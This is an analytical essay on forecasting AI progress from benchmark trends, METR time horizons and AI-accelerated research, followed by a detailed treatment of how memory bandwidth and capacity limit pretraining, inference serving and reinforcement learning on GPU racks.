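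Kaplan considers loss a good way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, and nothing in the table contradicts this, but loss is a poor predictor of how capable the finished model will be. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's curve as showing that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. A forecast that used compute to predict loss, and loss to predict benchmark scores, would have missed most of that progress. In 2026, OpenAI's loss began falling much faster without a matching speedup in its ECI scores.

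### From benchmark scores to real work

METR's time horizon is meant to express test results in terms of real work. METR estimates how long each task in its collection would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A five-hour horizon means the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert five hours, though the model itself may finish them in minutes.

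The measurements get less reliable as the tasks get longer. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

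Tasks that a computer can mark are also tidier than most jobs. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares METR-style horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons implied by the same models' ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Those ratios depend on a conversion from ECI to time horizon, which METR didn't measure directly. Critics told Naam that ECI may be the wrong starting point, that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of tasks at every length are impossible, no model can reach an 80% success rate. But even if the true ratio were a tenth of Naam's, it would be too large to ignore. Converting ECI to time horizon is the weakest step in the forecast, and extending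 a benchmark trend doesn't avoid it.

### Forecasts that extend a capability trend

The simplest forecast assumes that a measure such as the time horizon will keep growing at the same rate. METR's original data gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Its latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. They still do worse than people on work that requires judgment.

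A doubling time of 3.6 months means about tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold for seven months. Growth from a 40-hour week in November 2026 would reach a 2,000-hour working year around the middle of 2028 at the faster rate and in early 2030 at the slower one.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also dates a 90% acceleration in ECI to April 2024, and finds a 40% acceleration in the time horizon that October. Both roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with heavy reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. In its April 2026 follow-up, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Three of the measures had accelerated, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. Those three lean towards maths and programming, where computers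 can check answers. The fourth, a set of machine-learning tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, had not accelerated.

In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174, five points above the previous best. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that this score is above the earlier trend for reasoning models, though it is a single data point.

### Forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research

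If AI systems take over part of AI research, AI progress should speed up. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, includes this feedback in its forecasts.

The group's forecasting model uses effective compute. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that the group first used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an AI would need to automate coding. By August 2026, the group preferred to base this estimate on how much AI already speeds up software engineers. The rest of the forecasting model calculates how quickly effective compute grows as AI does more of the research.

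In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Three months earlier, the group's most aggressive forecaster gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

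The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about question difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the original rate of 1 gives 1.72, which fits the 1.7-fold acceleration from AI that Lifland and colleagues use.

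They then tried several methods. A linear extrapolation of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to work on, gave July or September 2027. An extrapolation of the speed-up that staff report in their own work gave mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its full model that matched a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026, the median was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026 made the median later.

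All of this depends heavily on why Anthropic sped up. METR concluded that a change in the growth of training compute did not explain it, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's finding and sees no clear bottleneck ahead. The blogger nostalgebraist offers a more ordinary explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's rate of improvement doubled in late 2025, which may be the same one-off gain arriving a year later. If so, it is weak evidence that AI is speeding up research, and the forecast for 2027 loses much of its support.

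### Which forecasts use FLOP

| Forecast | Current figure | Role of FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon trend (METR) | Doubles about every 3.6 months | None |
| ECI trend (Epoch AI) | Nearly twice as fast since April 2024 | None |
| Effective compute (Genewein and colleagues) | About tenfold a year | Direct input |
| AI-driven research (Lifland and colleagues) | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Enters the full model through effective compute, but not the simple extrapolations |

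A shortage of memory or packaging directly affects an effective-compute forecast. If TSMC packages fewer chips, the forecaster can enter a lower number and recalculate. A change in how much each FLOP contributes to capability is harder to account for, and a chip count doesn't show it. This can happen when chips wait longer for data from memory or when more of the useful work moves to inference.

Extending a trend line does not require a FLOP estimate, so errors in such an estimate cannot affect the forecast. It does assume that the causes of past growth will continue, including growth in compute, better algorithms and larger budgets for reinforcement learning. Packaging and memory have been scarce since late 2024, so the recent part of the trend already reflects the shortage. The time horizon has been doubling faster over that period, which is mildly reassuring. But someone extending the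 line would get no warning if the shortage became much worse, or if the gains that have offset it ran out. For this reason, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) adds compute to the time-horizon trend.

Forecasts of AI-driven research are exposed in both ways. They also depend on memory in another way, because AI systems that do research run inference.

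### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts for 2025 tended to predict faster progress than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls having thought it plausible that larger reinforcement-learning runs would bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. That jump did not happen, although the horizon's doubling time shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to 135. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on their quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

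In 2026 the forecasts were too low instead. In January Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already considered this much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of around 12 hours. The confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours, close to the most METR's tasks could measure. The horizon of a working week that Faisal reports for November is near the top of Cotra's original range, though METR had added longer tasks by then.

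*METR time horizons now 10x year* expected time-horizon growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of compute and companies could no longer scale it up so quickly. The latest doubling time shows no slowdown yet. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months, which was still too long. In August, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model assigned less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that the group now infers from METR's report.

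Lifland and Kokotajlo had also predicted in February that, leaving aside any help from AI, progress would slow because training compute and the number of human researchers would grow more slowly. Measured progress sped up instead. If METR is right about the cause, AI's contribution more than made up for any slowdown in compute growth. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic was catching up on reinforcement learning, and the slowdown may just come later than predicted.

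## When memory bandwidth, not arithmetic, limits a computation

Forecasting from compute requires assuming a level of utilisation, the share of their peak speed that chips actually achieve. In 2023, Epoch AI gave a range of 20% to 70% for AI training, so a bad assumption could put a forecast off by a factor of three. A simple model from 2008 shows when chips fall short of their peak because data reaches them too slowly.

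### The roofline model

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a computation performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Adding two long lists of 8-bit numbers, for example, has a very low intensity of one third of an operation per byte, because each addition reads two bytes and writes one.

If a computation performs W operations and moves Q bytes, the arithmetic takes at least W/peak seconds and the data movement takes at least Q/bandwidth seconds. A chip can fetch the next data while it works on the current data, so the shortest possible total is the longer of these two times. Dividing W by that total gives the highest speed the chip can reach:

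attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Williams, Waterman and Patterson proposed this formula in *Roofline* (2008) to help programmers see what limits their programs' speed. On a graph of speed against intensity, the bandwidth limit is a sloped line and the arithmetic limit is a flat one, which together look like a roof. The lines meet at the break-even intensity, which equals peak FLOP/s divided by bandwidth. A faster processor doesn't speed up a program below this intensity, and faster memory doesn't speed up a program above it.

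Williams and colleagues compared two generations of an AMD processor. The newer one had slightly more than four times the peak arithmetic speed but the same peak memory bandwidth, so its break-even intensity rose from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte. By this model, a program with an intensity below 1 operation per byte would run no faster on the newer processor, although someone comparing only FLOP/s would expect a fourfold improvement.

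Break-even intensities are much higher today. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips, can perform 720 petaFLOP/s on 4-bit numbers and has 576 TB/s of memory bandwidth. It therefore breaks even at 720 × 10^15 / (576 × 10^12), or 1,250 operations per byte. The newer GB300 rack performs 1,080 petaFLOP/s with the same bandwidth and breaks even at 1,875. Work with fewer than 1,250 operations per byte can't run faster on the GB300 unless the rack's larger memory makes bigger batches possible.

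These are datasheet figures, and real systems don't reach either limit. When Epoch AI fitted a similar model to 111 inference tests, the best fit had chips reaching 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak bandwidth, partly because the second figure also reflects time lost to communication between chips. At those efficiencies, the GB200 rack would spend equal time on arithmetic and memory access at about 2,700 operations per byte, so memory would limit more of its work than it would at datasheet speeds.

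### One matrix multiplication at different batch sizes

Each layer of a language model multiplies the numbers that represent each token by grids (matrices) of parameters, called weights. If a chip processes a batch of tokens together, it can fetch each weight once and use it for every token in the batch.

Suppose that one chip from the GB200 rack, with 10 petaFLOP/s and 8 TB/s, has to multiply a batch of tokens by a grid of 16,384 × 16,384 weights. At half a byte each, the weights take up 134 megabytes. Each token needs one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 537 million operations. If the inputs and outputs are also 4-bit numbers, which is a simplification, the times are:

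| Tokens in batch | Operations per byte | Arithmetic time (µs) | Memory time (µs) | Maximum share of peak FLOP/s |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 | 0.05 | 16.8 | 0.3% |
| 32 | 128 | 1.7 | 16.8 | 10% |
| 325 | 1,250 | 17.4 | 17.4 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 10,900 | 220 | 25 | 100% |

With the same model and chip, processing a batch of 325 tokens takes hardly any longer than processing one token. Beyond 325, the time grows in proportion to the batch size. When the chip processes only one token at a time, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, and generating text for a single user is close to this case.

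More generally, multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes 2MKN operations. With w bytes per number, the chip moves w(MK + KN + MN) bytes, so

arithmetic intensity = 2 / [w(1/M + 1/K + 1/N)]

The smallest of the three dimensions therefore matters most. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates that square matrices have to be about 900 numbers wide to keep an H100 fully busy at 8-bit precision.

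Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches because they use only some of their weights for each token. The open model Kimi K2.6, for example, has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token. If its tokens are spread evenly across its experts, the average weight is used for about one token in 31, so the batch would have to be about 10,000 tokens, rather than 325, for each weight to get the same use.

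### Why arithmetic limits most pretraining

In pretraining, the whole text is available from the start, so the model can process millions of tokens at once. GPT-3 and Falcon-180B, an open model from 2023, used batches of about 4 million tokens, thousands of times the break-even batch size in the example.

The batch is split across many chips, but each chip still multiplies large matrices. Falcon-180B's developers used 4,096 chips, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that each one multiplied matrices with dimensions of 12,288, 6,144 and 2,048. At 16-bit precision, these multiplications perform almost 1,400 operations per byte. On an A100, memory bandwidth is the limit only below about 200 operations per byte, so it could have been several times lower before it limited these multiplications.

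Memory capacity affects training differently, by determining how developers divide up a model. The 1.45-trillion-parameter model from the earlier scaling-law example would take 29 TB if training needs 20 bytes per parameter for the weights, their adjustments and the training program's records. Ten thousand B300s have 2,880 TB between them, which is plenty. But each chip holds only 0.288 TB, so one copy of the model has to be spread over at least 101 chips. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes four ways to divide the work:

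| Method | What each chip or group handles | When chips communicate |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Some of the tokens | Once per training step |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Between groups of layers |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of each weight grid | After every one or two multiplications |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | In every layer that has experts |

Developers usually combine them. Falcon-180B used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism, and 64 × 8 × 8 is 4,096.

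Link speed determines which combinations work. An H100 reads its own memory at 3,350 GB/s and exchanges data with nearby chips at up to 900 GB/s over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection. Between ordinary eight-chip servers, each chip can exchange only about 100 GB/s. Tensor parallelism needs the most frequent communication, so developers generally keep it within chips joined by NVLink.

The drawback of pipeline parallelism is that chips holding later layers sit idle until earlier layers finish. To reduce this idle time, developers split the batch into smaller pieces and feed them through one after another. With p groups of layers and m pieces, a simple schedule leaves chips idle for (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time, which is 18% for 8 groups and 32 pieces. Using more pieces reduces the idle time, but each piece then has fewer tokens and so a lower arithmetic intensity. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph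 describe a newer schedule that removes the idle time but uses about twice as much memory, so extra memory capacity can raise utilisation even when bandwidth isn't the limit.

### How large a training run can get

Large batches may not be enough to keep chips busy in much larger training runs. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a model ten times as large needs a hundred times the compute, and therefore a hundred times as many chips to finish in the same time. If the batch stays the same size, each training step takes only ten times as much arithmetic. Each chip then does a tenth as much work per step, split into smaller pieces, and the chips have to exchange data more often.

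Developers can use larger batches, but with diminishing returns. At each step, the training program estimates from the batch how to adjust the weights, and more tokens make that estimate less noisy. In the model that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, the improvement from one step is

maximum improvement / (1 + b_noise/b)

where b is the batch size and b_noise is a constant that depends on how noisy the estimates are. A batch of size b_noise gives half the maximum improvement, and doubling it gives two thirds. The point where larger batches start to lose much of their benefit is the critical batch size.

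Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed a three-month training run with 20 tokens per parameter. They let the batch size grow as the cube root of the number of parameters, and the number of layers grow almost as fast. They simulated only the main matrix multiplications and assumed that chips never fail, which makes the results optimistic. The simulation searches for the best way to split the model across eight-chip servers. They counted a run as too large once utilisation fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain.

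For ordinary models without experts, the limit is 3 × 10^27 FLOP on V100s, 3 × 10^28 on A100s and 2 × 10^28 on H100s. The H100 is about three times as fast as the A100 but has a slightly lower limit, because its memory and network bandwidth did not grow as much as its arithmetic speed. Developers can exceed this limit by accepting lower utilisation, and ten times as many chips would still give about five times the total speed.

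Adding chips can't overcome a second limit, the "latency wall". Each training step takes data forward through every layer and then back again, with at least four multiplications in series per layer. Epoch AI assumes a delay of 9 microseconds for each multiplication, which adds up to about 4 milliseconds in a 120-layer model. Training a model with 400 trillion parameters would take about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, spread over about 2 billion steps of 4 million tokens each. A three-month run would allow about 4 milliseconds per step, and the delays alone would use all of that time. Current runs are far from this limit. The earlier example of 10,000 B300s, with the same batch size, has about 1.7 seconds per step.

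Better hardware would raise the first limit, especially if several parts improved together:

| Hardware | Limit for efficient training (FLOP) |
|---|---:|
| H100 servers | 2 × 10^28 |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 |

The GB200 rack is a step towards the third row, since it joins 72 chips with NVLink instead of eight. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph did not simulate it. Its limit is probably higher than the H100's, but its chips also do arithmetic faster and so need more data. Newer chips have faster memory, but their arithmetic has sped up about as much. By the paper's formula, an H100 has to process about 590 tokens at a time at 16-bit precision to keep reads and writes of weight adjustments from slowing it down, and a B300 about 625.

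The assumptions about training matter even more than the hardware. In the paper's simplified formula, the limit is proportional to

(batch size × training time / number of layers)²

Doubling the batch size therefore raises the limit fourfold, and tripling the training time raises it ninefold. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has been growing by a factor of 1.4 each year, and suggests about nine months as the economic maximum. By the formula, a nine-month run on H100s could use almost 2 × 10^29 FLOP efficiently.

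Evidence on batch size also suggests that 2 × 10^28 FLOP is too low. According to Epoch AI, Zhang and colleagues found experimentally that the critical batch size is 17.75 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. This rule raises the limit to around 3 × 10^30 FLOP. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the constant as 22.91. For a run with 23 trillion tokens, the two versions give critical batch sizes of 34 million and 44 million tokens, about ten times the batch in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified calculation. An even steeper rule from the Chinese developer DeepSeek would raise the limit to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic.

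More recent work broadly supports larger batches. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) cites evidence that the critical batch size grows with compute, mainly because larger runs use more tokens. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested batches of up to 2 million tokens in runs of 10.4 billion tokens. Zhang's rule gives a critical batch size of roughly 1 million tokens for runs of that length, yet the best loss with the largest batch was within 0.004 of the best loss with smaller ones. All of these experiments are far smaller than a frontier run, so nobody outside the leading companies knows how large the critical batch size is at 10^28 FLOP.

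Data movement between and within chips is a weak reason to lower a forecast of pretraining compute for the next year or two. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a fortieth of even the pessimistic limit. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute. Money is also likely to become a problem before the latency wall does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a 10^30 FLOP training run would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

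### The memory wall

If arithmetic speed keeps growing faster than memory bandwidth, the break-even intensity keeps rising, and programs that once kept a chip busy start to leave it waiting for data. Epoch AI's 2023 figures have arithmetic speed doubling every 2.3 years and bandwidth about every 4.1. The arithmetic figure is for 32-bit numbers, so it leaves out the large gains from lower precision and from circuits designed for matrix multiplication.

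The gap is smaller in recent data. The table combines 16-bit arithmetic speeds from Epoch AI's current hardware data with the chips' memory bandwidths:

| Chip | Release | 16-bit arithmetic (petaFLOP/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Break-even (operations per byte) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| V100 | 2017 | 0.12 | 0.9 | 130 |
| A100 | 2020 | 0.31 | 1.55 | 200 |
| H100 | 2022 | 0.99 | 3.35 | 300 |
| H200 | 2024 | 0.99 | 4.8 | 210 |
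| B200 | 2024 | 2.2 | 8 | 280 |
| B300 | 2025 | 2.5 | 8 | 310 |

From the V100 to the B300, arithmetic speed doubled every 1.9 years and memory bandwidth every 2.6 years. Nearly all of the divergence came before 2022. From the H100 to the B300, arithmetic speed doubled every 2.2 years and bandwidth every 2.3 years. These figures come from a few Nvidia chips, not a fit to the whole market, but these chips do a large share of the world's AI work.

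Lower precision exaggerates how far arithmetic speed has outpaced memory bandwidth. The B300's 4-bit speed is 125 times the V100's 16-bit speed, while its bandwidth is only nine times as high, so the break-even point in operations per byte has risen about 14-fold since 2017. But a 4-bit number takes up a quarter as much memory as a 16-bit one, so the break-even point in operations per number has risen only about 3.5-fold.

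*Breaking AI's memory wall* (Chen, 2026) reports that memory bandwidth is still growing more slowly than processor performance. This is true over the whole period, and of the B300 if developers use 4-bit arithmetic, but for 16-bit arithmetic the gap has barely changed since 2022.

### Why the world's total bandwidth can grow faster

The world's total memory bandwidth depends on both the bandwidth of each chip and the number of chips companies buy. Bandwidth per chip doubles every 2.6 years, which is 1.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that total bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year, so most of the growth must have come from larger numbers of chips.

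Total bandwidth grew faster than total compute, which grew 3.4-fold a year in the same estimate. That can happen when buyers switch to chips with more bandwidth but the same arithmetic speed. Epoch AI estimates that the H200's share of combined H100 and H200 shipments rose from about 5% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 85% in the first quarter of 2025. This shift alone would have raised average bandwidth per chip by about a third without changing FLOP/s.

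Buying more chips doesn't change the balance between memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed within each chip. Two identical racks have twice the bandwidth and twice the FLOP/s of one, so their break-even intensity is the same. A workload that uses 0.3% of a chip's peak speed will still use 0.3% when there are ten times as many chips in the world, although they will be able to do ten times as much of that work.

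## How memory limits inference and reinforcement learning

During inference, companies serve many users at once so that their chips don't sit mostly idle. Memory determines how many users a chip can serve together and how quickly each gets an answer.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A language model handles a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole input in parallel. In decode, it writes the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

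Both stages use attention, the part of a model that lets a token draw on earlier tokens. In every layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens to score how relevant each token is, then adds up their values in proportion to the scores. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the chip stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again.

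Take a request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens:

1. During prefill, the chip applies each weight it reads to all 8,000 input tokens, and writes their keys and values to the cache.
2. In each decode step, the chip reads the weights again, reads the whole cache, does the arithmetic for one token, and adds that token's key and value to the cache.
3. The chip repeats the decode step until it has written all 1,000 tokens.

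Prefill uses each weight it reads from memory for thousands of tokens, while a decode step uses it for only one. Batching users narrows this gap for the weights but not for the caches, because each user has their own. The time spent reading caches therefore grows with both the number of users and the length of their conversations.

### Serving Kimi K2.6 on one rack

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how fast a GB200 rack of 72 chips could serve Kimi K2.6 to users who each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000. The model's trillion weights take 500 GB at half a byte each. Reading them at 576 TB/s takes 0.87 milliseconds per decode step, or 868 milliseconds for 1,000 steps.

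The cache takes up about 35 kilobytes per token, or 280 MB for each user's input. Reading one user's cache 1,000 times adds about 0.5 milliseconds. With U users on the rack, the total times in milliseconds are:

| Stage | Arithmetic | Memory |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prefill | 1.0U | 0.9 + 0.0005U |
| Decode | 0.3U | 868 + 0.5U |

Arithmetic limits prefill, while memory limits decode. The rack can overlap the two with chunked prefill, in which the arithmetic units start processing the next users' input while decode waits for memory. A full cycle then takes as long as the total arithmetic or the total memory access, whichever is longer.

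Epoch AI's article gives two values for decode arithmetic, 0.3U and 0.5U. It uses 0.5U to calculate the crossover, the number of users at which arithmetic takes over from memory as the limit:

1.5U = 869 + 0.5U, so U ≈ 870

The lower value appears to be correct. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion weights per token, which requires 64 billion operations and takes 0.09 microseconds at the rack's 4-bit speed. The model has 61 layers with 64 attention heads each, and during decode each head works with compressed keys and values 512 numbers long. By Epoch AI's formula, attention over an average context of 8,500 tokens requires 2 × (512 + 512) × 8,500 × 64 × 61, or 68 billion operations, which take 0.19 microseconds at 8-bit speed. The total is 0.28 microseconds per token, or about 0.3 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens.

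With 0.3U, the crossover is at about 1,090 users instead of 870, and the rack's maximum output is 15% higher:

| Users | Arithmetic (ms) | Memory (ms) | Rack output (tokens/s) | Speed per user (tokens/s) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 130 | 919 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 500 | 650 | 1,119 | 447,000 | 890 |
| 1,090 | 1,410 | 1,410 | 769,000 | 710 |
| 4,000 | 5,200 | 2,869 | 769,000 | 190 |

Adding users up to the crossover raises the rack's output a lot and slows each user only slightly. Adding more users beyond it leaves the output the same, so each user gets a smaller share.

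The correction also affects the result for decode alone. If arithmetic took 0.5U, it would take nearly as long as memory access in very large batches. At the corrected 0.3U, memory access takes at least 1.7 times as long as arithmetic for any number of users, because users in a batch can't share their individual caches.

### What real systems achieve

Epoch AI fitted its efficiencies, 65% for arithmetic and 30% for bandwidth, to 111 real tests of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core architecture. The fit also included a delay of 5 milliseconds per decode step for communication between chips, scheduling and other overheads.

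That delay matters most when there are few users. At 30% of peak bandwidth, reading the weights takes 2.9 milliseconds, which is less than the fixed delay. Each user would get at most about 127 tokens per second, compared with more than 1,000 in the ideal case, and faster memory alone would not make up the difference.

Putting the two efficiencies into the formulas above raises the crossover from 1,090 users to roughly 8,700, so memory limits a real rack over a much wider range than the datasheet figures imply. Small changes in the inputs would move this number a lot, because arithmetic time and memory time now grow at similar rates as users are added. The estimate also leaves out speculative decoding, which most big providers probably use. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. If this cuts the number of decode steps to a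 third, the crossover falls to about 670.

Epoch AI's final estimate for the rack is 400,000 output tokens per second with speculative decoding, down from 640,000 before calibration. The estimate is partly an extrapolation, because most of the test systems were much smaller than a full rack. The uncalibrated model overestimated the test systems' speeds fivefold on average, though the error was smaller in the tests with the highest output.

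### Long conversations

Epoch AI applied the same method to all of the world's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of total computing power:

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per request | World output (tokens/s) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million |

Inputs 16 times as long cut output by a factor of 40. Some of the drop comes from arithmetic, because each token is compared with every earlier token, so the work grows with the square of the input length. Epoch AI finds that at 25,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit with only 130 users.

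That result assumes that every request must be processed from scratch, which is unrealistic for AI agents. A coding agent sends the same growing conversation back to the model after each action, so the model has already processed nearly all of the input. If the rack still has the cache, it only needs to run prefill on the new part. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 95% of the input can come from the cache and that long agent sessions now dominate commercial inference traffic.

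The benchmark replays the request lengths, timing and reuse of real sessions with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, according to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*. Faisal (2026) reports in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* that the median request has about 142,000 input tokens and only 444 output tokens. Users volunteered the sessions, which were all for coding, so the numbers may not describe other agents well.

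Reusing the cache saves arithmetic but takes up memory. With Kimi K2.6, the cache for 142,000 tokens would be about 5 GB. A GB200 rack has 13.4 TB of memory, so after storing the weights it would have room for about 2,600 conversations of that length. An agent's cache is unused while the agent waits for a program to finish. The operator can keep the cache in memory, move it to slower storage, or delete it and redo the prefill later.

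If a server deletes a session's cache, it has to process the same text again when the session resumes. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius, which ran 512 coding sessions on a server with eight B300s. When the server could keep caches only in HBM, 60% of its prefill work went on text it had already processed. Adding shared flash storage for the caches raised output per chip 3.7-fold. WEKA sells storage, so it had a reason to choose a test with a large gain, but the result shows that too little memory capacity can waste computation as well as bandwidth.

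### Why longer outputs make models more capable

The cost of generating text affects capability because models do better when they generate more of it. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that accuracy on a hard maths competition rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute that o1, its first reasoning model, used to reason before answering. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%.

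If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of tokens, each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points, so a company that loses a quarter of its token output loses about 40% of the gain from one doubling. This loss is modest for one model on one test, and it stops mattering once the model gets nearly everything right, but extra tokens still help on harder tasks.

Reasoning models have also improved faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. The difference can't be credited to longer outputs alone, because reasoning models also get more reinforcement learning and developers have put most of their effort into them.

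Long outputs are the least efficient kind of work for current chips. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a reasoning-model chip, attributes these models' need for much more memory bandwidth to long outputs, low arithmetic intensity and tight limits on delay. At 35 tokens per second, which Epoch AI takes as the slowest acceptable speed, a model needs almost ten minutes to write 20,000 tokens of reasoning. More chips let a company serve more users or run more attempts in parallel, but do little to reduce the time one long chain of thought takes.

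### Why reinforcement learning is mostly inference

In reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from attempts made by its current version or a recent one, so the developer keeps generating new attempts throughout the run. A program or another model scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely.

By the usual rule of thumb, generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six. Generation is therefore only a quarter of the operations, but it can easily take most of the time. Suppose a developer trains Kimi K2.6 on GB200 racks, and each attempt grows from a short question to 20,000 tokens:

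| | 1,000 attempts at once | 10,000 attempts at once |
|---|---:|---:|
| Generation speed per rack (tokens/s) | 101,000 | 355,000 |
| Training speed per rack (tokens/s) | 750,000 | 750,000 |
| Share of time spent generating | 88% | 68% |

The generation speeds use Epoch AI's calibrated bandwidth and delay, without speculative decoding. The training speed assumes 40% of the peak 8-bit rate. The calculation leaves out attention during training, which would lower the share of time spent on generation, and the time chips wait for the longest attempts to finish, which would raise it. According to the documentation of OpenRLHF, a popular open-source training framework, generation takes about 80% of training time, which is within this range. The share may be different in the leading companies' runs.

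If generation takes 80% of a reinforcement learning run's time and its speed depends entirely on memory, doubling the chips' arithmetic speed would make the run only 11% faster. Doubling their memory bandwidth would make it up to 67% faster. In pretraining, faster arithmetic helps more than extra bandwidth. A forecaster who adds up the FLOP/s of a company's chips would treat each upgrade as helping pretraining and reinforcement learning equally.

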